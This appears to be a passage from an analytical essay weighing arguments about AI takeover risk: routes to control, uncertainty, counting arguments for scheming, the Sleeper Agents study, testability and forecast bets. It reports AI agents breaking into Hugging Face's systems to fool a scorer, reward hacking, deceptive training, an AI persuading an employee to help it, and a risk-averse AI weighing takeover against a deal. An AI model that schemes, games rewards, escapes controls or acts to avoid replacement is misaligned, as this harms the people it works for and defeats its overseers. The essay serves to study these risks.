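Here I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the agent can take. Each runs from 0 to 1. Taken literally, the formula implies that raising an agent's intelligence from 0 to 1 can never increase its competence by more than half if its knowledge and control stay the same. The formula therefore assumes the priority of control, which Luuk calls a hypothesis. A superintelligence is worrying largely because it might use its intelligence to gain control, and the formula accounts for that only if C also rises.

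Luuk separately discusses the possibility that an AI might talk one employee into helping it. A well-designed system still requires approval from several people through separate channels before anyone can take a dangerous action.

The slow-experiment argument is strongest against scenarios that need a new physical technology, such as Yudkowsky's. It is weaker against Karnofsky's, in which AIs can get a long way with money, existing machines and human allies. Luuk also makes an exception for purely digital work, where tests can run quickly and in parallel. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing this kind of work.

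### What known routes say about unknown ones

The Existential Risk Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods people had already thought of. A commenter on the post replied that any AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of another strategy. Neither side can settle the matter this way. As in any rich domain, nobody can list the unknown routes, but that does not show that one exists.

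Checking known routes still provides some evidence. Suppose you think it equally likely that the world is fragile, so that each route to takeover has a 30 per cent chance of working, or robust, so that each has a 2 per cent chance. You examine three routes and none works. The chance that the world is fragile falls from 50 to 27 per cent. If there are 20 further routes that nobody has thought of, the chance that at least one works falls from 67 to 51 per cent, which is a real change but still leaves a high risk. RAND's results would justify a smaller change, because RAND ruled out only one of the three methods.

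How strongly the failure of known takeover routes suggests that unknown ones would fail depends on why the known ones fail. Nuclear war falls short of extinction because there are too few warheads, which is almost no evidence about other methods. But many methods, including some nobody has thought of, would require controlling physical systems and avoiding detection, so defences that make these harder should help against unknown routes too.

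Someone could still believe that every complex system has a flaw that gives access to its most dangerous functions, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk accepts that, if so, restricting an AI's control would be futile and people could rely only on giving it the right goals. But he replies that the AI would have to find the flaw, gain the access needed to exploit it and act before anyone responded, and whether it could do so depends on the particular system. Engineers can pay skilled people to attack a system, but if the attacks fail, the engineers learn only that it resists human attackers.

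## Whether uncertainty about a smarter agent cuts both ways

Nobody can list every route by which a superintelligence might take power. A sceptic can accept this and object that, if we can't predict its plans, we may not be able to predict whether it would harm anyone.

The economist Tyler Cowen made this case in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He argues that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what changes they would bring, and he expects AI to be just as hard to foresee. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He also warns that because it is easier to destroy than to create, it is easier to imagine how things could go wrong than how they could go well. He thinks people therefore become more pessimistic the longer they argue about AI, and mistake their pessimism for foresight.

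The objection is strongest against writers who stress their own ignorance. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can foresee what a superintelligence will want or how it would win, so a critic can fairly ask how they know it would kill everyone.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that "we have no idea what will happen" does not imply "it will be fine". He imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Someone could list 100 things the aliens might do, such as studying us or buying uranium, and give extinction a 1 per cent chance as one item in 100. But that figure depends on how finely the list divides the harmless outcomes. Past cases don't settle the matter either. About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have not wiped out humanity, but by Alexander's count about a dozen human-like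 species have each produced a more intelligent successor that wiped them out.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, giving any statement a 50 per cent chance, has a similar flaw. Applied to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change little", it gives three mutually exclusive outcomes a total probability of 150 per cent. His 33 per cent estimate of the risk of extinction comes from thinking about AI in particular. Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, so it matters which things people don't know.

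### Four kinds of ignorance

| What people may not know | In a game against Stockfish | In a conflict with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Its moves | Unknown | Unknown |
| Its goal | The rules fix it | Training may leave it unclear |
| Its abilities | Thousands of games measure them | Nobody has a record to consult |
| The world's response | Only the two players can move the pieces | Governments, companies and other AIs may all act |

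Chess shows that someone can be confident about the result without knowing the moves, a state that Arbital calls Vingean uncertainty. But it shows this only for a game in which people already know the other relevant facts, including the player's goal. Arbital notes that Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves but knew how it chose them. They had written that part of the program themselves, and nobody writes a language model's goals in the same way.

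You can't predict who will be checkmated from a player's skill unless you also know the player's goal, since a strong engine could be trying to lose. If bystanders may also move the pieces, you can't even be sure that the player will get what they want.

Kraus calls three questions about Yudkowsky and Soares's case unsettled: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed, and what the world will do before a superintelligence exists. These roughly match the last three rows. None of his doubts depends on being unable to foresee the AI's moves.

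Cowen's historical examples mostly concern distant effects on society. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk* who is optimistic about AI safety points out that an engineer can predict a certain reactor design might melt down without predicting the long-term effects of nuclear power. A technical claim about what training does to an AI's goals could likewise be made without predicting AI's long-term effects, but it would need evidence comparable to what engineers have about reactors, and the theory of AI goals is far less mature.

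### Three probabilities

To illustrate how much each kind of ignorance matters, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a superintelligence has goals opposed to ours, a 50 per cent chance that such goals lead to a contest, and a 99 per cent chance that the AI wins it.

P(AI defeats us) = P(opposed goals) × P(contest, given opposed goals) × P(AI wins, given a contest)

= 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.99, or about 15%

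| Change to one figure | Chance that the AI defeats us |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| AI is certain to win a contest | 15.0% |
| AI wins only half of contests | 7.5% |
| Contest is 90% likely | 26.7% |
| Opposed goals are 60% likely | 29.7% |
| Opposed goals are 5% likely | 2.5% |

The chess analogy supports only the last of the three probabilities. If it made the AI certain to win a contest, the total would rise by about 0.15 percentage points. Two people can therefore agree that a superintelligence would beat us and still give estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of twelve. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also separates the claim that AI systems will have bad goals from the claim that they could take control.

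Being unsure of a probability doesn't by itself lower the chance of defeat. Someone who thinks the chance of opposed goals is equally likely to be 5 or 55 per cent should use the average, 30 per cent. The chance of defeat does change if the uncertainties are linked. Suppose developers are equally likely to be careful or careless. With careful ones, opposed goals are 5 per cent likely and would lead to a contest 20 per cent of the time. With careless ones, the figures are 55 and 80 per cent. The averages are still 30 and 50 per cent, but the chance of defeat is about 22 per cent instead of 15, because careless developers make both opposed goals and a resulting contest more likely.

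### Why proponents think ignorance about goals is bad news

Those who expect disaster reply that ignorance about an AI's goals should make people more worried, because few possible goals leave room for humans. This is a counting argument. The post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if you draw from a collection with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, you should expect an X. Someone who picks up a random key should expect it not to fit the lock, even if they know nothing about it.

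The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains a version of this in its answer on why an AI might not pursue what its developers trained it to pursue. They write that there are "many ways to perform well in training". If you train an AI to paint your barn red, it might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely some mixture of these. Any of them gets the barn painted. They answer the question of what a much smarter version would pursue with "Who knows!"

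They then argue that an AI with unfamiliar goals would have little use for people. The central claims of the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. The answer to *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* adds that most possible minds do not value the existence of minds very different from their own. A superintelligence of that sort would probably take resources in a way that left no space for other civilisations. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, our extinction "would be a side effect" and would not require the AI to resent us.

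Yudkowsky and Soares draw their evidence that training produces unintended goals mostly from evolution. Squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to, probably without knowing that it helps them survive the winter. Humans evolved a taste for sugar when sweet food was usually nourishing, and now eat sweets that harm them. Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll asking people whether they would pay $1 to have a million children around the world, each carrying one of their chromosomes. In genetic terms this equals about 21,739 ordinary children, but nearly half of the more than 1,500 respondents refused. They tell readers not to take the poll too seriously, since the sample was unrepresentative and some people may have distrusted the "shady superbeing" making the offer.

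Kraus objects that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, invent new tests and change what they reward. The examples also don't show that goals come out at random. People want food, sex, friendship and children, all of which are related to reproduction. Training rewards seem to limit which goals appear, even when they don't produce exactly the intended one.

### Belrose and Pope's attack on counting

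*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope on the AI Optimists blog, attacks a related argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had argued in a report that almost any long-term goal could motivate an AI to scheme, while an AI that did well in training without scheming would need fairly specific goals. So he expected that, other things equal, training would be more likely to produce a schemer.

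Belrose and Pope reply with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. Their example is a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. A rule could fit all 992 and give almost any answers to the rest of the 100 million possible sums, so nearly every rule that fits the examples gives wrong answers elsewhere. If the number of such rules determined what the network learned, it would memorise its examples and fail on new problems, but in practice such networks learn to handle new problems.

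Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained bad networks, which were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. The bad networks' weights were often similar to those of good networks, but ordinary training still found a network that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope say the mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how you divide up the possibilities, as with the list of things aliens might do. The principle works for dice because people design them to land on each face equally often.

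They also doubt that an AI has a separate slot for a goal, which training fills from a long list of possible goals. Like Dennett, they treat talk of goals as a way of describing patterns in behaviour. They imagine a hospital planning system that generates many plans and picks the one that a trained program rates least likely to cause a malpractice lawsuit. Given more plans to choose from, they say, the system would find ones that exploit quirks in the rating, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, but it would not blackmail the hospital's administrators to prevent lawsuits. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

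Alexander Turner, who proved the 2021 theorem about power-seeking, came to a similar conclusion about prominent counting arguments in a memo on his website, TurnTrout. He worried that some proposals put to policymakers in Washington rested on unsound arguments.

### Answers to the attack

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave the main answer in the discussion under the essay. He argued that Belrose and Pope counted the ways a network could behave, when they should have counted the settings of its weights, because training picks settings and many settings can produce the same behaviour. A simple rule needs only some of the weights to be exactly right and leaves the others free, so more settings produce it than produce a list of memorised answers. Counted this way, the argument correctly predicts that networks learn general rules.

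Hubinger then applies this to scheming. Suppose the goals people want take 20 bits to specify, while "some long-term goal or other" takes 15, with the details left to chance. Each additional fixed bit halves the share of random programs that qualify. Programs with some long-term goal would then be 2^5, or 32, times as common as programs with the goals people want.

Belrose answered that training a neural network is nothing like picking programs at random. Hubinger accepted that applying such theory to real systems is "quite fraught", and he considered experiments a better guide. For the *Sleeper Agents* study, his team deliberately trained models to behave deceptively, and later safety training failed to remove the deception from the large models. Critics replied that because the team had trained the models to deceive, the study couldn't show whether deception would arise by itself or how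 hard it would then be to remove.

Carlsmith's answer was that people can't do without something like indifference. If you know only that one of a town's 1,000 inhabitants is a murderer, you would give any particular inhabitant a small chance of being guilty, even though the murderer wasn't chosen at random. This is a good defence of counting as a starting point. But a detective who has interviewed the suspects should no longer rely on counting, and developers similarly know a lot about how they trained an AI.

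A different commenter tested the supplement's version against an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. An AI trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. This is the error that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. When the researchers moved the coin around in a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin. This shows that a little variety in training can correct the error, even though countless strange goals would still have fitted the games.

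The researchers could correct the error because they knew what to vary. For a superintelligence, the crucial variation would be a real chance to take power, and developers can't safely include that in training. They could simulate it, but the AI might recognise the simulation. Similarly, the other commenter, Steven Byrnes, argues that an AI capable of scheming could do well in training with any goal, because behaving well would serve that goal. He accepts that counting provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think AIs will not scheme.

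Belrose and Pope seem right that the number of bad goals is not a probability, and the supplement's "Who knows!" can't justify near-certainty. But their own figure of 0.1 per cent needs support too, since refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming. They do offer some evidence against it, but only in outline. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue.

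Scheming is also just one way for goals to be opposed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to get a passing score, which is close to what their training rewarded and unlike a random draw from all possible goals. They still broke into another company's systems. If goals usually end up near what training rewards, people can forecast them better than the counting argument implies, but those goals may still lead to harm.

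### The AI is uncertain too

A superintelligence would also have to deal with things it couldn't foresee. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes this its main point about complex systems. Markets and societies also predict and steer, so they would respond to whatever the AI did, and it would face many opponents under "radical uncertainty". Some of these systems may also be computationally irreducible, which means there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to let them run.

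As the pinball example showed, an agent that can correct its errors doesn't need long-range forecasts. The review's point is stronger when applied to the AI's decision to start a conflict, since an AI that couldn't tell how people and rival systems would respond might prefer to leave them alone.

How strongly uncertainty would deter a smarter agent depends on its attitude to risk. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes teaching AIs to be risk-averse, as humans are. An AI with the wrong goals might then accept a modest guaranteed payment rather than gamble on a takeover. He compares this to rich democracies, where rebellions are rare because people have too much to lose.

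Suppose an AI values taking over the world at 100, a deal with humans at 20 and a failed takeover at 0. If it cares only about the average result, it will attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If it is instead risk-averse and judges each result by the square root of its value, winning counts as 10 and the deal as about 4.5, so it will attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above about 45 per cent.

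In both cases, an AI that is 99 per cent sure of winning attacks. The proposal therefore works best when AIs are strong enough to be dangerous but unsure of victory, or when an AI is so easily satisfied that the deal is almost as good to it as ruling the world. This also links two of the probabilities in the earlier calculation, since anyone who raises the chance that the AI would win should usually also raise the chance that it would start a contest.

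The AI would also have to believe that people would keep the deal. If it didn't, uncertainty about people could instead push it to attack early, in case its developers replaced it.

### Lopsided stakes

If the chance of defeat is 15 per cent, defeat is unlikely, but the risk may still justify great caution, since few people would board a plane with a 15 per cent chance of crashing. Kraus, who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have not proved their thesis, says that "uncertainty cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

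This is a claim about what people should do, so it can be right even if the disaster never comes. Suppose extinction would be a loss of 1,000 units. A precaution that cuts its chance from 15 to 10 per cent is then worth up to 50 units. For someone who thinks the danger is a tenth as large, the same precaution cuts the chance from 1.5 to 1 per cent and is worth up to 5 units, so that person can still support less burdensome precautions.

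Cowen anticipates the comparison with a plane and replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. He expects the relative calm of recent decades to end whether or not America builds advanced AI, and he fears that waiting would let China take the lead. In the example, if the precaution raised the chance of an equally bad disaster by six percentage points, it would do more harm than good. So lopsided stakes don't automatically favour stopping AI development, though they do favour finding out more about each risk. Cowen supports research on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

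His agnosticism is a good reason to distrust any single detailed scenario, but it doesn't justify treating the total danger as negligible. If the AI would win 99 per cent of contests, the chance of defeat is below 1 per cent only if the chance of opposed goals multiplied by the chance that they lead to a contest is about 1 per cent or less. Each could be 10 per cent, for example. A sceptic may have good evidence for such figures, from how training works or how governments would react, but being unable to foresee the future isn't evidence for them.

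Near-certainty of disaster is at least as hard to defend. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Three equal probabilities would each have to be about 99.8 per cent to give that total. Chess can make a figure like that plausible for who would win. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* points out that people who expect disaster disagree about why the AI's goals would lead to it, which is a reason to doubt such a figure for the goals. Its author still takes the risk seriously, but is wary of assigning it a high probability.

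## Whether the argument can be tested

Anyone who is almost certain that a superintelligence would defeat humanity should be able to name something that would make them less certain. Some critics reject the argument partly because they think the people who make it can't do this.

### The charge

The fullest version of this criticism is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay that Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu published in November 2025 in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They ask for a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals that has evidence behind it, and admit that it would be unreasonable to ask to see an unfriendly superintelligence. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

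They also complain that no evidence seems to count against the book's view. They say Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get capable ones to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with both. The critics compare this method to theology because it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist.

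The three have a commercial interest in the question. They founded Mechanize, which their announcement, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*, describes as "a startup focused on developing virtual work environments". Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI, which would probably hurt that business. This is a reason to check the essay's claims carefully, but Barnett held this view before the company existed. In an online discussion of MIRI's plans, he complained that its researchers rarely predicted anything new that would happen before the disaster. He put the chance of doom this century below 20 per cent, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80.

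In the forum question *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a reader of Bostrom and Yudkowsky complained of finding a list of possible routes to extinction instead of one clear line of argument. Whenever someone rules out one route, the reader said, another appears. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case for their claims".

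These criticisms contain three separate complaints:

- Nothing that anyone could observe before a catastrophe would count against the argument.
- By refusing to name a mechanism, its defenders hide weak premises.
- The argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would have Stockfish beat an amateur who has an extra queen.

### What counts as a test

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory has to rule something out. "All swans are white" rules out black swans, so finding one would refute it. No search could refute "There is a black swan somewhere", because the search may have missed the swan, yet that claim is true. Popper thought that science couldn't test unfalsifiable claims as they stood, but not that they had to be false or meaningless.

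The argument's conclusion is only that a hostile superintelligence would win a conflict with humans. A human victory would be strong evidence against this, but nobody should start such a conflict to test it. No length of human survival could disprove the broader claim that a superintelligence will one day kill everyone, because the day may still be coming, just as failing to find a black swan doesn't prove that none exists.

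Many people who write about AI risk prefer a Bayesian test, which doesn't require an observation to refute anything. It asks how much likelier the observation is under one view than under another:

odds after = odds before × P(observation, under the first view) / P(observation, under the second view)

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that training usually gives AIs goals opposed to ours. The table gives made-up probabilities for two kinds of observation.

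| Observation | Chance if goals are usually opposed | Chance if they usually aren't | Your belief in opposed goals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot behaves well in ordinary use | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| A chatbot behaves badly in ordinary use | 10% | 1% | 91% |
| An agent that thinks nobody is watching keeps a rule that costs it points | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| An agent that thinks nobody is watching breaks the rule | 60% | 10% | 86% |

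Good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence for either view, because both lead us to expect it. A million polite conversations with one model are not a million independent observations, since the model is probably polite for the same reason each time. An agent's behaviour when unwatched is a much better test.

The test is less informative if the agent can tell it is being watched. Suppose this raises the chance that an agent with opposed goals keeps the rule from 40 to 85 per cent. Your belief that the agent has opposed goals is then 49 per cent if it keeps the rule, and rises only to 60 per cent if the agent breaks the rule. With these figures, a pessimist who dismisses a good result on the grounds that the AI recognised the test should also give less weight to a bad one.

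The same arithmetic shows why people on both sides are wrong to talk as if no evidence could bear on the argument. The average of your possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely you are to reach each one, must equal the 50 per cent you started with. So if bad behaviour would raise your fear, good behaviour has to lower it, at least slightly. In the discussion of MIRI's plans, one commenter pointed out that its researchers had grown more pessimistic over the years. If observations had caused this, other observations could have made them less pessimistic. Another commenter replied that a mathematician can learn something overnight without observing anything. That is true, but the new confidence then depends on reasoning that other people can check only if someone writes it down.

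Kokotajlo, who was also in that discussion, concluded that a theory can only be untestable relative to another theory. If two theories make the same predictions until it is too late, they can't be tested against each other. On this view, people who expect AI to go well can't count polite chatbots as evidence for their view if the pessimists expected polite chatbots too.

### Predictions about the time before a catastrophe

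The Mechanize founders think the behavior of polite chatbots counts as evidence against the argument. They argue that millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations the training data never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained these systems to sound friendly, so their friendliness reveals little about what the systems want. The founders reply that, by that reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody.

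The comparison is less damaging than it sounds. People trust the cookies because colleagues have had many chances to poison each other and almost never do, but there is no such record for AIs that could get away with a takeover. S.K., a LessWrong user who replied to the essay, points out that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying.

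That answer implies, though, that as AI systems come closer to being able to win, more of them should try, and some should misjudge their chances and fail. Yudkowsky and Soares are reluctant to rely on such failures as warnings. They argue that developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on an AI that could. The essay objects that most power lies between those extremes. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. The essay argues that AIs will pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice problems and correct them. Kraus also finds no clear reason to expect a clean break between weak and dangerous AIs.

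So the claim that no warning will come needs separate support. It requires either that AI jump from harmless to unstoppable, or that every AI in between be patient and hide well. Either could be true, but it would be an added premise in the argument.

Defenders also reply that people often know how a process will end without knowing the steps in between. One commenter's example is a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is less than one in a billion billion. The chess forecast is also easy to test, because anyone who doubts that Stockfish will beat an amateur can arrange games between them.

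Critics can reasonably answer that someone who understands why an outcome will happen can usually predict something on the way to it, without predicting any particular move. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand. The law that predicts the atom's decay also implies that, out of a million such atoms, about half will decay in the first minute. In the chess example, the amateur's position will usually be getting worse by move 20.

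There are exceptions. Leonardo da Vinci correctly inferred from birds that people could fly, although his designs had flapping wings and successful aeroplanes don't. But his reasoning showed only that flight was possible. Barnett did not dispute that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to the claim that it would probably kill everyone.

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* gives a more even-handed reply to the essay. It agrees that the pessimists' view is hard to falsify, but says this doesn't make the view wrong and that sceptics have a similar problem. Some sceptics think it will be easy to give AIs the right goals, and others think it will be hard but that people can keep control anyway. Both groups expect developers to test and fix AI as engineers have fixed other technologies. Much of the disagreement between pessimists and sceptics therefore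 comes from what they believed at the start. The author would like the safety community to make claims that anyone could verify.

### The missing mechanism

Some critics want to know exactly how the AI would win. Nobody could give its exact moves whether or not the danger is real, so their absence is not evidence for either view.

The better complaint is that people can say "it would win somehow" and skip questions they ought to answer. Barnett listed several about the Stockfish analogy. Why assume that one side's gain is the other's loss? Why would all the humans be on one side and all the AIs on the other? Would the AI want to win, and does winning mean killing everyone or just gaining more resources? These questions are mostly about the argument's premises about goals, conflict and skill, and people can answer them without describing any moves.

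S.K. replied that the book's argument is easy to summarise, and did so chapter by chapter. But premises also tend to change during the debate. Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of misbehaviour by existing AI systems as evidence of "alien drives", including a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler and models that cheated on coding tasks. The Mechanize founders answered that these are all recognisably human vices. S.K. then gave the stranger example of GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it online.

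One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* called the whole dispute a red herring, arguing that a human who became superintelligent might also be disastrous for everyone else, so an AI's goals need not be alien to be dangerous. Another replied that this was a different argument from the book's. Both seem right. The new argument may be better, but if defenders can replace a premise whenever someone attacks it, no criticism will seem to weaken the conclusion. It would help if defenders said how much their confidence fell when they gave up the old premise.

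The forum complaint about Bostrom's many routes has a similar answer. The defenders should become somewhat less confident if one route is ruled out, just as they should after RAND's study.

### An argument that proves too much

As titotal's games against Stockfish without its queen showed, "the better player wins" is false as a general rule. The full five-premise argument avoids this mistake by requiring that the agent not start from a hopeless position, so the objection works only against the short version people tend to use in conversation. But the full argument doesn't specify how large a disadvantage is hopeless. Suppose an AI escapes from its developer next year and engineers shut it down within a day. Critics could conclude that control works, and defenders could say that the AI began from too weak a position. Neither side would have to change its mind unless it had said beforehand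 what kind of AI, starting with what access, should succeed.

### Observations that would bear on each premise

People can test the five premises separately, mostly on systems that are too weak to be a serious danger.

| Premise | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Models trained in different ways keep pursuing similar unintended goals when researchers change the rewards and the monitoring | Developers say in advance which goal a training method will produce, and the model keeps to it in unfamiliar situations |
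| Conflict | Agents that already have what they need for a task go on taking more, or break deals once it pays | Agents keep their agreements when they believe nobody will find out |
| Skill | AIs beat teams of experts who have practised against them and have other AIs to help | People keep finding cheap tricks that defeat each new generation |
| Room | Better models go on winning by larger margins where information is hidden and experiments are slow | The margins stop growing although the models improve |
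| Position | Agents that start with little access regularly get past realistic controls in exercises | Agents fail at this even after many attempts and several generations of models |

Some results of this kind already exist. The failed attempts to repair KataGo lower confidence in the premise about skill, at least for programs that learn only one game. The odds engines should make people less sure that a poor start is hopeless.

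In all these tests, an AI that wants to look weak may not do its best, so its failure to get past the controls is better evidence when researchers have other reasons to think it was trying. The tests also measure systems less capable than those the argument is about, so the results have to be extrapolated, as the Elo formula is for rating gaps for which there are no games. The tests could still show which way the evidence is moving if both camps write down their expectations first. Otherwise, each result is likely to cause the kind of quarrel that followed the MechaHitler episode.

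### Forecasts that people have checked

The Mechanize founders have lost a bet of their own. In April 2022, after a forum post gave more than a 30 per cent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. At even odds, they bet that no more than one of seven milestones would happen by the start of 2026. The milestones included:

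- a score above 80 per cent on every subject in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students
- a training run on hardware worth $1 billion
- a robot that could wash dishes and put them away about as fast as a person.

Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the deadline. Barnett wrote afterwards that they had been making "quite poor predictions", and noted that a model could score 25 per cent on MMLU by guessing.

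Yudkowsky did somewhat better on the Olympiad. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave AI a 16 per cent chance of success. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expects AI to advance more gradually, had settled on about 8 per cent for a gold medal by 2025, according to the description of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that their experimental models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

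The result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figure as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted them equally on this subject should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. That difference is modest, and both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), a newsletter from a group that tracks AI progress, the medals were also weak evidence of how fast AI was improving. The five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed.

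Yudkowsky's older record is worse. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right, but this record justifies giving less weight to Yudkowsky's confidence. Forum critics point out that he expected a small group with clever code to build advanced AI and paid too little attention to computing power. A defender answered that better algorithms account for about half of recent progress, so Yudkowsky was partly right.

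Some people credit MIRI with predicting that AIs would cheat to get their rewards. A commenter under the forum copy of the Mechanize essay replies that researchers had already seen this in 1998, before MIRI existed. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In 2025 the Mechanize founders listed such cheating among the most plausible future risks. That forecast has held up. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so mostly to fool a scorer, though an attack on another company is also closer to what the pessimists feared.

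A few people have bet on extinction. A pessimist who won an ordinary bet would be dead before collecting, so the optimist pays first. The economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky must repay him with winnings if the world still exists at the start of 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes another bet, which runs to the end of 2027. Both bets are still open, and their outcomes will mostly test forecasts of when extinction will happen. If a pessimist thought there was a 10 per cent chance of extinction by the end of 2027 and a sceptic thought there was almost none, survival to that date would be only about 1.1 times as likely on the sceptic's view as on the pessimist's.
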